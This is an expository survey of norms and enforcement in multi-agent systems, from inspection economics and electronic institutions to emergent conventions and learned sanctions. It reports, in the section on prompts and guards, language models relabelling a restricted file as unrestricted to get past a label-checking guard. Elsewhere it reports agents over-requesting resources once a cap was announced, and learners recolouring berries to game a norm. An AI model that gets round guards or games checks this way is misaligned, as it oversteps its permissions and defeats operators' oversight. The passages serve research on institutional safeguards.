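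Inspection errors raise the fine needed to deter overdrawing and cause honest agents to be fined. Suppose an inspection catches 90% of overdrawers but also wrongly accuses 10% of honest agents. Overdrawing then raises the expected fine by only 0.2 × 0.8 × F, so the fine must exceed 18.75 to deter it, and an honest agent loses about 0.375 per round to false accusations. Halving the inspections and doubling the fine leaves this loss unchanged, so only more accurate inspections can reduce it.

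*Agentic AI, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and the Institutional Turn* (2026) gives a simpler condition: compliance becomes an equilibrium when the sanction exceeds the largest gain from deviating. This is correct only if detection is certain or the sanction is already discounted for the chance of escaping it. A fine of 4 at the store meets the condition, but it deters agents only if the operator inspects more than three rounds in four.

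Research on norms long assumed perfect monitoring. Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout dropped that assumption in *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems* by distinguishing several types of monitor, and Criado (2018), in *Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-agent Systems*, dealt with monitors that lack the resources to watch everything. When better sensors are too expensive, a designer can change the norm to fit the monitor. If a camera at the store records visits but not quantities, the operator could forbid a second visit instead of a second unit. This catches nearly every agent that overdraws, but it also punishes an agent that came back for a dropped tool and misses one that draws two units in a single visit.

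The advantage of enforcement over both the valve and a penalty built into the reward is that somebody can review the case afterwards. An agent that overdrew to fight a fire can appeal its fine, and the operator can return it.

### Institutions for language-model agents

Electronic institutions turned these ideas into software in the years after Shoham and Tennenholtz's work. They divide activity into scenes and specify which role may send which message in each. In an auction scene, for example, only a registered buyer may bid, and only while the lot is open. According to *Where Reliability Lives* (2026), AMELI, an early platform of this kind, enforced such rules regardless of how the agents worked internally.

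That independence is valuable for language models. Anagnou and Salge note that research on normative systems usually assumes that the experimenter built the agents' way of handling norms, but nobody may know how a language model handles them. Many language-model agents operate outside any institution. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes norms for such agents as mostly implicit or stated in ordinary language, with the model correcting itself by reasoning about its principles.

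Common software for building agents does supply parts of an institution. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists what comes built in and what the organisation that uses it must add:

| Framework | Built in | Still to add |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Checks on inputs and outputs, activity traces, explicit handoffs | Narrower permissions at handoffs, checks on each action, a record of data's origins |
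| CrewAI | Roles, sequential or hierarchical processes | An enforcement point, agent identities |
| AutoGen / AG2 | Conversation rules, isolated code execution | Traces that connect separate chats, narrower permissions at handoffs |
| Claude Agent SDK | Permissions, limits on each agent's capabilities | A record of data's origins, narrower permissions between agents |

Imposed rules often fail to cover handoffs between agents. If an agent that is allowed to read payroll files passes a task to another, the second agent should receive only the access the task needs. Without a rule requiring this, permissions can spread through the group even if every agent follows its own rules.

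A permission check at the right point can be very effective. In *Governance-Aware Vector Subscriptions for Multi-Agent Knowledge Ecosystems*, Johnson (2026) added one to a shared knowledge base that notifies agents of new material on their topics. Contributors can restrict how others use their material, such as by excluding marketing. In a test with 50 simulated agents, 78 of 158 notifications broke a restriction when the check was off. With it on, the system sent only the 80 permitted notifications. This result mainly confirms that the code follows its rules. The check relies on agents to state their own purpose, so a marketing agent that declares itself scientific would get past a ban on marketing use.

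*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) places the check just before an irreversible act and requires evidence from an independent authority rather than the agent's word. For example, an agent that wants to pay an invoice might have to obtain confirmation of delivery from the warehouse. The agent finds out what evidence it needs at the check, and can plan and reason freely until then.

Permissions only cover acts that a program can refuse. *Institutional AI* (2026), a framework that builds on the electronic institutions, adds sanctions. Its rules form a public graph whose nodes are an agent's possible standings and whose edges are the permitted moves between them. A machine-readable manifest defines the graph, and a program called the controller applies it. A companion paper with the same main title tests the design on language models in a simulated market and adds a log that nobody can alter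 except by adding entries.

The store's manifest could define the standings "good", "warned" and "suspended". When an inspection finds a second draw, the controller looks up the agent's standing, checks that the manifest contains a matching edge, moves the agent from "good" to "warned", and logs the evidence and the edge. The next offence brings a fine or a suspension. The designer can calculate how much an agent can gain from this leniency. With q = 0.2, an agent in good standing can overdraw for five rounds on average before its warning, gaining 15. If warnings expire, it can do so again.

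### Prompts, guards and relabelled files

Abdullah X (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, compared several institutions on the same tasks. A language model working for organisation Alpha holds a restricted file and needs a specialist. Alpha's own specialist is allowed to see the file. A specialist at organisation Beta offers a better result, but may receive the file only after approval or authorised removal of the sensitive parts. Four models each played 96 scenarios under each of six institutions:

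| Institution | Rule broken (of 384) | Task completed within the rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 86.5% |
| Short prompt | 27 | 90.9% |
| Detailed prompt | 0 | 95.1% |
| Detailed prompt plus the file's original permission | 7 | 93.5% |
| Guard that checks the file's current label | 22 | 93.2% |
| Guard that checks the file's origin | 0 | 95.6% |

No model succeeded in sending the file improperly under either the detailed prompt or the origin guard. With the prompt, none tried, while with the guard, models tried in 51 episodes and were stopped every time. In 44 of those episodes, the model then found a permitted way to finish the task.

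The other guard failed because it relied on a label that the agent could change. The model relabelled the file as unrestricted, and the guard then let it through to Beta. One model, DeepSeek V3.2, accounted for 18 of the 22 cases. Nobody had told it to look for a loophole, although its instructions did mention that the guard checks the current label. A valve on the store should therefore count draws at the tap rather than rely on a number that the agent reports.

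These results don't show that a good prompt is as safe as a good guard. The detailed prompt told the models that relabelling does not lift the restriction, and relabelling was the trick that defeated the label guard. Zero breaches in 384 is also compatible with a true rate of almost 1%. After the original permission was added to the prompt, there were seven breaches, which suggests how sensitive prompts can be to their wording. The origin guard doesn't depend on wording, but it protects only against the transfers its designer defined.

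Announcing a limit can also lead agents to ask for more than they need. In a second experiment, four agents asked for shares of 100 units of computing power, and the system capped each request at 30. Agents that needed less than 30 asked for exactly 30 in 2 of 512 decisions when they did not see the cap, and in 23 when they did. Adding an instruction to request only what the task needed reduced the number to zero. The cap was the same throughout, so announcing it caused a small part of the over-asking.

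### When the rules grow old

A law fixed in advance fits the system its designer had in mind. Shoham and Tennenholtz admitted that designing a law in advance is sometimes impossible, because the designer may not know what the agents will be like, or the agents may change. For example, a warehouse that keeps adding robots will eventually leave the range covered by their proof for Traffic Law 2. They offer another law for crowded grids, under which trips take up to 4n steps, but someone has to notice when to switch to it.

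Minimal laws forbid as little as possible, so fewer changes require a new law. External rules are also easy to replace. An operator who changes a number in a manifest changes the rule for every agent at once, whereas changing a soft term may require retraining all of them. *Governance by Design* (2026) adds procedures that human institutions use to change rules, including appeals, a register of precedents and a defined way to amend the constitution. Programs can also propose new norms while a system runs, and some language-model agents write rules for themselves.

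These replies explain how to change a rule better than how to know when it needs changing. Logs help if they record refusals as well as breaches. The store's operator could learn from ten blocked attempts to draw water during fires that the rule lacks an exception, but only if the valve recorded them. The operator would still have to read the log, and any fix would come too late for the first fire.

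Frequent amendments also make the law less useful, because its usefulness depended on each programmer being able to count on it. If a warehouse reverses its one-way roads at noon, a robot that misses the announcement will drive against the traffic. To prevent this, every robot has to switch at the same step or stand still until all of them have switched.

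## Do simple learners settle on conventions without a designer?

Sometimes there is no rule to amend because nobody foresaw the choice. Suppose factory robots have been working for five years when new parts arrive that can be attached with either of two new fasteners. Both work, but robots that choose differently face an expensive conversion when they join their parts. The robots' designer could not have named the fasteners in advance but could have given the robots a general rule for learning from experience. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the emergence of social conventions*, use this example to ask whether such a rule is enough for the robots to agree. In simulations it usually is, although the speed varies enormously and some populations remain split between two conventions.

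### Choosing a side of the road

In the basic experiment, a program repeatedly picks two agents at random from a population, and each chooses to drive on the left or the right. Both get +1 if they choose the same side and −1 otherwise. The agents can't recognise one another or see what the whole population is doing. Their learning rule must not mention "left" or "right", since a rule like "always pick right" would set the convention in advance.

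Shoham and Tennenholtz's rule is called highest cumulative reward. An agent adds up the payoffs that each action has brought it within its memory, and it switches if the other action has a higher total than its current one. An action it hasn't tried has a total of 0. One agent's first seven meetings might go like this:

| Meeting | Agent drives | Partner drives | Total for left | Total for right | Next choice |
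|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | left | +1 | 0 | left |
| 2 | left | right | 0 | 0 | left |
| 3 | left | right | −1 | 0 | right |
| 4 | right | right | −1 | +1 | right |
| 5 | right | left | −1 | 0 | right |
| 6 | right | left | −1 | −1 | right |
| 7 | right | left | −1 | −2 | left |

After six meetings the agent has met three left-drivers and three right-drivers, so its totals are equal and it keeps driving on the same side. The seventh meeting breaks the tie, and the agent adopts that partner's side. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that in this game the rule always amounts to following the majority of the partners an agent has met. If slightly more agents drive on the left, most agents will meet more left-drivers than right-drivers, and the lead tends to grow.

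Their convergence theorem covers a wider class, which they call social agreement games. Let both agents get x if they both choose the first action and y if they both choose the second. If they choose differently, one gets u and the other v. The class requires that:

- none of the four payoffs is zero
- x or y is positive, and if both are, they are equal
- u or v is negative.

For populations of more than four agents with a long but finite memory, the probability that everyone has agreed approaches 1 as the agents keep meeting. Once they all agree, they never leave the convention. The proof shows that from any starting point some possible series of meetings leads to agreement, so one will eventually occur. It gives little information about how long this takes, because such a series may be extremely unlikely.

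The time any rule of this kind takes to reach agreement must grow at least in proportion to n log n, where *n* is the number of agents. An agent learns nothing until it meets another, so every agent needs at least one meeting. After *t* meetings, the expected number of agents that have met no one is about n·e^(−2t/n), which falls below 1 only when *t* exceeds (n/2)·log n, or about 230 meetings for 100 agents.

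### It pays to forget

In simulations with 100 agents, the highest cumulative reward rule came close to this limit, provided the agents had the right amount of memory. Too much memory hurt because agents still relied on early meetings, which took place when the population was divided and reflected choices that other agents had since changed.

Shoham and Tennenholtz ran 4,000 trials of 800 meetings each and counted those in which more than 85% of the agents ended up on the same side. This happened in 3,010 trials when agents had full memory, and in 3,298 when they wiped their memory each time they switched sides. Agents did best when they remembered only the last 2*n* to 3*n* meetings in the whole population of *n* agents. Since each meeting involves two agents, a window of 3*n* meetings contains only about six of an agent's own. With that window, all the agents agreed in fewer than 3*n* log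 *n* meetings, roughly six times the theoretical minimum.

Agents took longer to agree when they updated less often. This was not obvious beforehand, because agents that react to every meeting might have kept switching back and forth. When updates were more than about 100 meetings apart, agents did better using only what had happened since the last update than using their whole history.

The exact rule seems not to matter much, at least in this game. Shoham and Tennenholtz also tried rules that weighted payoffs instead of adding them up, and got much the same results. In 1995, Walker and Wooldridge compared sixteen update mechanisms among agents that moved around a grid looking for food. In some, agents followed the majority they had seen, while in others they could pass on their experience. Local information was again enough for a convention to spread. *Modeling the Emergence and Convergence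 of Norms* (Brooks, Iba and Sen, 2011) derived mathematical predictions that matched large simulations.

### Learning from changing partners

In *Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning*, Sen and Airiau replaced these special-purpose rules with general learning algorithms. They used the term "social learning" for learning a game by playing many different agents rather than the same partner repeatedly. Instead of adapting to one partner, a social learner needs a policy that works with whoever comes next. The best policy keeps changing because the partners are learning too.

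Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau (2008), in *Norm Emergence Under Constrained Interactions in Diverse Societies*, tested 225 learning agents on a 15-by-15 grid. Agents received a reward of 4 for matching and a penalty of 1 for failing to match. The researchers counted a norm as established when the average reward reached 3.5, which means that agents matched in 90% of their meetings. Q-learners took about 100 rounds. WoLF-PHC, an algorithm that changes its policy faster when it is losing, took about 1,000. Fictitious play, which responds to how often partners have chosen each action, took about 50,000. All three settled on a convention, but the 500-fold difference in speed could determine whether the result is useful in practice.

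The learners settled on left and right about equally often. A single agent that always drove on the right did not speed up agreement, but four did. When one agent always drove on the left and another always drove on the right, in every run all the learners still settled on one side, including some next to the agent that always drove on the other side.

### Local conventions that block agreement

On the grid, agents agreed faster when they met only their immediate neighbours. Mukherjee and colleagues had thought this might instead produce patches with different conventions, which would take a long time to merge. They attribute the faster agreement to how often the same neighbours met.

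Villatoro, Sen and Sabater-Mir, in *Topology and memory effect on convention emergence*, found the opposite on a ring. Agents agreed sooner when each could meet more of the population, up to about 30%. When agents meet only the two beside them, a convention has to pass through many agents to spread around the ring, and different stretches settle on different sides in the meantime.

The two studies differed in their networks and payoffs, and also in how they decided that a norm had emerged. Mukherjee and colleagues used a threshold for the average payoff, which a population can pass while still split between two conventions. If the left half of their grid drove on the left and the right half on the right, only neighbours along the border would clash. About 96% of meetings would still match, giving an average payoff of 3.8, which is above the threshold. This measure can therefore make small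 neighbourhoods seem to settle on a convention faster than they do. Villatoro and colleagues waited until all the agents chose the same action, because they had seen populations pass the usual 90% threshold and then switch to the other convention.

In some networks, the agents never reached full agreement. Villatoro and colleagues connected a few hubs to one another and gave each hub some followers that could meet only that hub. The payoffs also depended on past choices. When two agents met, each earned something only if it chose the action that was more common in their combined memories, and its payoff increased with how often it had chosen that action before.

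Suppose a hub has three followers and a link to one other hub, and the two hubs have settled on different sides. In each round, every agent picks a partner from its neighbours. The three followers always pick the hub, their only neighbour, and the hub picks a follower three times out of four. The hub averages 3.75 meetings per round with its followers and 0.5 with the other hub. If both agents learn from every meeting, the followers' influence on the hub is 7.5 times as great as the other hub's. If only the agent that started the meeting learns, it is 3 times as great. In the experiments, the two conventions persisted when both agents learned. When only one learned, they usually gave way to a single convention, though slowly.

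Cordova and colleagues attribute the spread of norms between groups to weak ties, meaning infrequent contacts. But a tie can be too weak to spread a norm, as the hubs show. Villatoro and colleagues gave agents a larger reward for interactions with well-connected partners. This helped in networks where some hubs had many more links than others, but when all the hubs were equally well connected, neither convention prevailed. For a designer, two local conventions may be worse than slow agreement, because each group works smoothly on its own and the problem appears only when the groups interact.

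### More options and worse conventions

A choice between two sides of the road is one of the simplest possible conventions. When Shoham and Tennenholtz gave agents more options, the number of successful trials fell slowly. It halved only when agents had more than four times as many options, and fell to a third only when they had more than eight times as many. All the options in these games were equally good, and every mismatch carried the same penalty.

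Learners do worse when mismatches between the best options are heavily penalized. Yang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Heuristic Learning towards Efficient Norm Emergence*, gave 100 agents six options. When two agents chose the same option, the reward was 10 for four of the options and 7 for the other two. Two agents that chose different options from the better four lost 30 each, while any other mismatch scored 0. Ordinary social learners settled on one of the options worth 7.

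The payoffs in the first few rounds explain this result. Against a partner that chooses at random, one of the better options yields 10 in one case out of six, 0 in two and −30 in three, an average of about −13. One of the safer options averages about +1. By the time the agents have some idea of what others will choose, they have already learned to avoid the options that would serve them best. The resulting convention is stable and nobody designed it, but everyone would be better off with another one.

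Yang and colleagues got around this by adding supervisors. Each supervisor collected the experiences of a group of agents, forbade actions that looked poor, and recommended better ones. The agents and supervisors were also optimistic, giving extra weight to the best payoff an action had brought and how often it had done so. With both features, the population reached a convention worth 10. With either one missing, it still did so when there were three options, but not when there were six. The supervisors did not know the right answer at the start, so the population still found the convention itself, but the designer had to supply a chain of command.

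### Agreeing on a name

In the experiments so far, agents choose from a fixed list. In the naming game, which grew out of Luc Steels's work on artificial languages in the 1990s, they make up the options themselves. The agents have to agree on a name for an object, and each has a list of names that starts out empty. In every round, a random speaker addresses a random listener:

1. The speaker says a name from its list, chosen at random, or invents one if the list is empty.
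2. If the listener doesn't have that name, it adds it to its own list.
3. If the listener does have it, both agents delete every other name from their lists.

Suppose the speaker has "blick" and "dax" and the listener has "dax", "wug" and "fep". If the speaker says "dax", both keep only that name. If the speaker says "blick", the listener adds it and has four names, while the speaker still has two.

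The last rule produces the agreement. Without it, agents would keep collecting names until everyone knew all of them. They would then always understand one another but never settle on one name.

It is possible to see how pruning works once only two names, A and B, are left. Let a be the share of agents that know only A, b the share that know only B, and c the share that know both. Going through the possible meetings gives the expected change per round in the number of agents of the first two kinds:

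- only A: ac + c² − ab
- only B: bc + c² − ab

The difference between the two is c(a − b), which is how much A's lead over B grows per round on average. Whichever name is ahead therefore tends to pull further ahead as long as some agents know both. If 40% know only A, 30% know only B and 30% know both, the lead grows by an average of 0.03 agents per round. If the names are exactly level, chance breaks the tie. Language models have since played versions of this game, though their training data already contains many human conventions.

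### Neural agents that copy one another

In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) trained populations of small neural networks to talk about colours and photographs. Two agents see the same scene of two to ten items. The speaker uses one of 100 initially meaningless symbols to indicate one item, and the listener guesses which item it is. If the guess is right, the speaker becomes more likely to use that symbol again. The listener learns the right answer either way. Agents take turns in both roles, and none has access to another's internal workings.

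The researchers also gave listeners an imitation loss, which made a listener more likely to use the speaker's symbol when it later described a similar scene. Lerer and Peysakhovich used a similar term to teach a newcomer an existing convention, but here no convention existed at the start, so the agents copied one another's first attempts. The imitation loss had a weight of 0.2, compared with 1 for guessing correctly.

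Toquebiau and colleagues measured success as the share of correct guesses, and conventionality as the chance that two random agents would use the same symbol for the same item in the same scene. With 10 agents and two million interactions, the averages over 10 runs were:

| Images | Success without imitation | Success with imitation | Conventionality without | Conventionality with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
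| Colours | 99.5% | 99.1% | 76.5% | 93.2% |
| Objects in natural scenes | 99.1% | 99.6% | 53.8% | 94.1% |
| Celebrity faces | 98.6% | 97.4% | 68.4% | 82.7% |
| Everyday scenes | 97.9% | 96.5% | 66.5% | 81.9% |

Imitation thus raised conventionality by 14 to 40 percentage points and lowered success by at most about 1.4 points. However, an imitation weight of 1 was too high on the faces, where it raised conventionality only a little further, to 87.3%, and reduced success to 89.3%.

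The agents could succeed without a shared language. When half the population only spoke and the other half only listened, success ranged from 83% to 98%, but conventionality was below 14% on every set of images. The listeners had learned each speaker's private vocabulary, much as agents in a naming game without pruning would learn every name. Adding imitation raised conventionality on the faces only from 13.8% to 18.9%. Switching roles makes agreement useful to an agent because it can then use the symbols it has just understood.

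A common language did help newcomers. Toquebiau and colleagues trained populations of 100 agents until they reached 95% success and then added a new listener. The listener needed about 10,000 interactions on average to learn a language that had developed without imitation, and fewer than 5,000 when imitation had a weight of 1.

Population size made surprisingly little difference. After each agent had taken part in about 100,000 interactions on the natural scenes, conventionality was 91.2% among 10 agents, 91.6% among 100 and 92.0% among 1,000. Success fell slightly, from 99.0% to 97.4% and then 95.9%. Giving each agent the same number of interactions meant raising the total from 500,000 for the smallest population to 50 million for the largest. These populations had no fixed neighbourhoods, so the results don't show that a thousand agents would agree this well if they were divided into groups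 like Villatoro and colleagues' hubs and followers.

The agents settled on what each symbol meant without being told. With the faces, for example, they came to use one symbol for smiling, young and blond people and another for grey-haired men. But the designers chose the agents' tendency to imitate, the alternating roles and the size of the vocabulary, and the first two strongly affected whether a shared language appeared.

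### When holding back has a cost

The road conventions in these experiments pass the three tests for an emergent norm, but no agent treats driving on the wrong side as a breach. A clash harms both drivers equally, and neither intends it as a punishment.

More importantly, every agent in these games does best by matching the others. Even in Yang and colleagues' game, where agents settled for 7 instead of 10, no agent could gain at another's expense by breaking the convention. Their agreement is therefore not evidence that learners would hold back at the shared store, where taking an extra unit brings an agent 3 whatever the others do.

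Shoham and Tennenholtz's theorem does apply to a prisoner's dilemma, the two-player form of the problem at the store. Their rule is certain to lead to cooperation there eventually, but in simulations it was so slow that they considered it useless for most practical purposes.

The guarantee also depends on how the payoffs compare with 0, the total that the rule gives an untried action. Suppose all five agents sharing the store use highest cumulative reward and start by taking an extra unit. Each ends the round on −1. Holding back, which nobody has tried, has a total of 0, so all five switch to it and never switch back. But the payoffs leave out the unit that each agent needs and draws in every round. If that unit is worth 2, all the payoffs rise by 2, and each agent gets +1 in the first round instead of −1. The total for taking then keeps growing, and nobody ever tries holding back.

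In both versions, an agent gains exactly 3 by taking, so the incentives are the same and only the zero point differs. Shoham and Tennenholtz acknowledge that their rule needs payoffs with a meaningful zero, and they suggest that agents could compare payoffs with their average so far rather than with zero.

In the first version, the agents hold back only because they never discover what they would gain by taking an extra unit. Most reinforcement learners would discover this, because they occasionally try random actions. Such agents will keep holding back only if taking more no longer benefits them, for instance because the others punish it.

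## Can reinforcement learners come to enforce norms on one another?

Agents at the store will hold back if taking an extra unit brings enough punishment. Suppose four witnesses see an agent take an extra unit worth 3. Each punishes it with probability *p*, and each punishment reduces its reward by 5. The agent then expects to lose 20*p*, which exceeds the unit's value once *p* is above 0.15, so the witnesses can deter it without being very strict.

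But a witness who punishes also loses something, say 2, so each witness does best to leave the punishing to others, and if they all do so, *p* is zero. Reinforcement learners are especially prone to this second-order free riding because they start by trying actions at random. Each will punish an offender now and then, lose 2, and learn to stop, perhaps before the offender has connected the punishment with the extra unit.

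Envious agents overcame this problem in one of Hughes and colleagues' games, but other researchers have looked for a reason to punish that depends on a shared rule.

### Punishing those that look away

In 1986, the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed supporting a norm with a metanorm, under which agents also punish anyone that sees a breach and lets it pass. At the store, the three other witnesses may then punish a witness that looks away. If each does so with probability *p*, and each punishment reduces its payoff by 5, looking away loses the witness 15*p* on average and saves it 2. It is therefore worse off looking away once *p* exceeds 0.133.

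Axelrod's simulation had 20 agents. A defector gained 3 points and each of the others lost 1. When one agent punished another, the punisher lost 2 and the punished agent lost 9. Each agent inherited a level of boldness and a level of vengefulness. It defected when the chance of being seen was lower than its boldness, and its vengefulness was the probability that it punished a defection it saw. The agents did not learn, but their traits evolved. After every four rounds, the most successful agents left two copies of themselves and the least successful left none, with occasional mutations. Axelrod concluded that agents would become bold and stop punishing without a metanorm, under which they also punished those that let defectors off. With the metanorm, agents used the same vengefulness for both kinds of punishment, and the norm held in all five runs of 100 generations.

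*Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (Galan and Izquierdo, 2005) reran Axelrod's simulation 1,000 times, for up to a million generations each. The norm was nearly always in place after 100 generations, as Axelrod had found, but it usually collapsed later.

The norm collapsed because it had suppressed defection too well. Suppose every agent always punishes what it sees, and each of the other 19 sees a defection with probability S. The defector gains 3 and each other agent loses 1, which puts the defector 4 ahead of any one of them. Punishment costs the defector 171S on average and costs each other agent 2S, which reduces the lead by 169S. Selection therefore favours defecting only when S is below 4/169, or about 2.4%. But a witness that doesn't punish is just as unlikely to be seen. It saves 2 and loses an average of 162S to the 18 agents that might catch it, so it does better by not punishing when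 S is below about 1.2%. When nobody defects, vengefulness has no effect on payoffs and can drift downwards by chance. If it does, few agents punish the bold mutants that appear later.

Surprisingly, a stronger temptation to defect protected the norm. When Galan and Izquierdo raised the gain from defecting from 3 to 10, the norm held in almost all runs, because agents defected often enough for others to catch those that failed to punish defectors. Other changes destroyed the norm. In Axelrod's version, an agent could gain at most 3 per round by defecting but lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish. Galan and Izquierdo thought this unrealistic, since people may complain about a colleague who is late but seldom about those who don't complain. When they divided the losses from punishment for failing to punish by ten, the norm collapsed quickly.

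Another replication, *The evolution of metanorms*, generally supported Axelrod. It also found that agents did not need to punish defectors and lenient witnesses with the same probability, whereas Galan and Izquierdo thought the norm was unlikely to last unless the two probabilities were linked. If they are right, a metanorm needs a designer to impose that link.

Punishment can also be made automatic. In *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* (Yaman, Leibo and colleagues, 2022), agents learn by reinforcement which job to do, and a table fixes how much an agent in each job rewards or fines agents in every job. A search program changes entries in the table at random and keeps a change if the group does better, with a small penalty for each extra rule. The resulting tables made agents reward others for doing useful jobs that those others would otherwise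 have avoided. Although no designer wrote these rules, agents could not refuse to apply them, so the experiment concerns what sanctions can achieve once agents are willing to impose them.

### A taboo on a harmless berry

Axelrod's agents had punishment built in as a possible move. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked whether agents could learn to punish from scratch in a game they saw only as coloured pixels. A journal version followed in 2022.

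Eight agents at a time, drawn from a population of 12 learners, spent 1,000 steps collecting berries. The berries came in 24 colours and were worth 4 each, but one colour was poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent ate a poisonous berry, every further berry became worth only 1 to it. By then the agent had eaten many other berries and struggled to tell which had done the harm. A taboo can help with this kind of problem because punishment follows the act at once. Köster and colleagues compare such a taboo to the custom among some Latin American groups of cooking maize with ash. The ash helps the body absorb niacin and so prevents a serious disease, but the people who follow the custom generally can't explain it.

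Each agent could fire a beam, which cost it 20 and cost an agent it hit 35. Köster and colleagues compared three sets of rules:

- *No taboo.* Firing at another agent never brought a reward.
- *A taboo on the poisonous berry.* An agent that ate one changed colour in the eyes of the others. Hitting a marked agent earned 35, a net gain of 15, and removed the mark.
- *Two taboos.* Eating one particular harmless berry led to the same mark.

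The agents learned to avoid the poison only when there was a taboo, and they learned in stages. They first stopped hitting unmarked agents, then became good at hitting marked ones. They began to avoid the forbidden berry last, because avoiding it is worthwhile only if others punish reliably.

The pointless second taboo improved this learning. At first, agents with two taboos ate more forbidden berries and punished one another more than agents with one. Later, they ate fewer, even though twice as many colours were forbidden. They also went longer without eating poison throughout training. Some populations with one taboo relapsed into hitting unmarked agents, but none with two taboos did. Each hit on an unmarked agent lowers the group's reward by 55, compared with 20 for a marked one. The likely explanation is that the second taboo gave agents more marked targets to practise on, since chasing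 and hitting a target takes the same skill whatever it has eaten. Galan and Izquierdo's result with a stronger temptation has a similar explanation. In both cases, agents kept punishing because there were enough breaches to punish.

In a comparison of 30 populations, groups with the pointless taboo earned clearly more only in the third and fourth tenths of training. Their advantage tended to grow, though not steadily, when the poison took longer to act or there were more kinds of berry. It was largest with eight players, the number used in the main experiment. These results are too limited to recommend that designers add pointless rules.

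The witnesses in this game had no reason to free ride, because a correct hit was worth nearly four berries, and they had to race one another for the reward. Köster and colleagues compare the arrangement to medieval Iceland, where a "lawspeaker" declared the rules and private individuals enforced them. The agents learned whom to punish, how to do it and what to avoid, but what was forbidden was already built into the environment, which Köster and colleagues call a clear limitation.

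### Learning what the group disapproves of

The next step was to let the agents decide what to punish. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, did this with the Classifier Norm Model, which has four parts:

1. *Public sanctions.* Whenever one agent has another within range of its beam, the system records what the first agent saw and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval and holding fire as approval. Every agent receives the full record.
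2. *A classifier.* Each agent trains its own network to predict, from a single image, the probability Ψ that an agent in that situation would fire. The loss is −log Ψ if the agent fired and −log(1 − Ψ) if it did not. A prediction of 0.8 therefore gives a loss of 0.22 if the agent fired and 1.61 if it held back.
3. *A pseudoreward.* An agent that fires gains α if its own classifier puts Ψ at 0.5 or more, and loses β if Ψ is lower. Holding fire brings neither. In the main experiments, β was twice α.
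4. *A freeze.* After 50 or 100 million steps, depending on the game, the classifier stops learning. The agent's behaviour can still change.

The agent also earns the game's ordinary reward, so it learns to avoid whatever makes others fire at it. The pseudoreward addresses second-order free riding by giving each agent its own incentive to punish what the others punish.

Agents let most chances to fire pass, so a classifier trained on the raw record would predict approval of nearly everything. Vinitsky and colleagues instead gave the shots and the missed chances equal total weight. Suppose agents meet grey and red neighbours equally often and fire at 3% of the grey ones and 1% of the red ones. With equal weights, Ψ is about 0.60 for grey and 0.33 for red. Agents then gain by firing at grey neighbours and lose by firing at red ones, so a slight difference that arose by chance can grow into a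 rule. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect.

The model was tested in two games. In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more common it is, so a field of one colour yields about three times as much as an even mix. Half the agents get a reward of 2 for a red berry and 1 for any other, and the other half get 2 for green and 1 for any other. All of them would rather eat than plant, so the group has to agree on a colour and get its members to plant it. The second game is a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution, in which cleaning both kinds equally achieves nothing.

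In both games, agents take on the colour of the work they did last and turn grey when they have only been eating. A first hit from the beam freezes an agent for 25 steps. A second hit soon afterwards reduces its reward by 10 and removes it from the game for a while.

Vinitsky and colleagues ran the first game 20 times and the second 10 times. In both, groups with the classifier earned more than groups of the same learners without it, even after subtracting the losses from punishment. Agents with the classifier fired about as often as those without it in the berry game and more often in the cleaning game, so the improvement did not come from less firing. Instead, they chose different targets. In the berry game, they more often hit agents that were idle or planted a minority colour than agents that planted the dominant one.

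Some runs settled on blue, which no agent preferred. Agents average a reward of 1.5 per berry in an all-red or all-green field but only 1 in an all-blue one. But if an agent had planted red to move the group away from blue, the others would have fired at it for planting a minority colour.

These outcomes pass all three tests for an emergent norm. Nobody specified the colour, separate runs settled on different colours, and agents that deviated did worse because of how the others reacted. The agents also treated deviation as a breach, unlike the learners that settled on a side of the road.

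However, the designers left almost nothing open except the norm's content. They supplied the beam, the public record and the motivation to punish in line with the group. They also made past conduct visible as a colour, which the classifier relied on because it saw only one image at a time. Once nearly all the berries were one colour, there was little left to plant, and agents that had worked earlier turned grey and looked idle. These agents learned to cheat by continually recolouring berries so that others would not mistake them for free riders. Vinitsky and colleagues stopped this by making agents keep their colour longer as the field became more uniform.

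Vinitsky and colleagues also removed or changed parts of the model in the cleaning game, with ten runs for each version. Agents that learned only from sanctions they had seen themselves did better than agents without the classifier but worse than agents with public sanctions. Setting α and β to the same value reduced the group's earnings slightly. When they never froze the classifier, earnings rose quickly and then fell. They could not establish why. Once agents stop doing what the group disapproves of, the classifier may get no more examples of that behaviour and stop recognising it as disapproved. Metanorms failed in a similar way when breaches became rare.

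Freezing the classifier solves this problem but stops the group from revising its norm. If a disease struck the blue berries, a group that had settled on blue would still classify agents that plant red as offenders.

The model could keep agents from overdrawing at the store if α were larger than the reward of 2 that an agent loses by punishing. But it would enforce the opposite norm just as well if agents happened at first to punish restraint more often than overdrawing. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that in some games their agents might settle only on harmful norms.

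### Assuming that there is a rule

Learning a norm from sanctions took these agents tens of millions of steps. The agents in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) need only a few hundred, because they are built to assume that the group shares some set of rules that most members follow. They only have to work out which rules these are, and they do so without sanctions.

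The method uses Bayes' rule. For each candidate rule, an agent calculates how likely the others' actions would be if the rule existed and if it did not. Suppose a newcomer to the store thinks there is a 5% chance that taking extra units is banned. It expects an agent to take an extra unit 90% of the time without a ban and 10% of the time with one. Holding back is good evidence of a ban because it goes against an agent's own interest. When the newcomer sees an agent hold back, the odds of a ban rise ninefold, and the probability goes from 5% to 32%. A second such observation raises it to 81% and a third to 97%. If the newcomer's threshold for complying is 95%, it then starts to comply.

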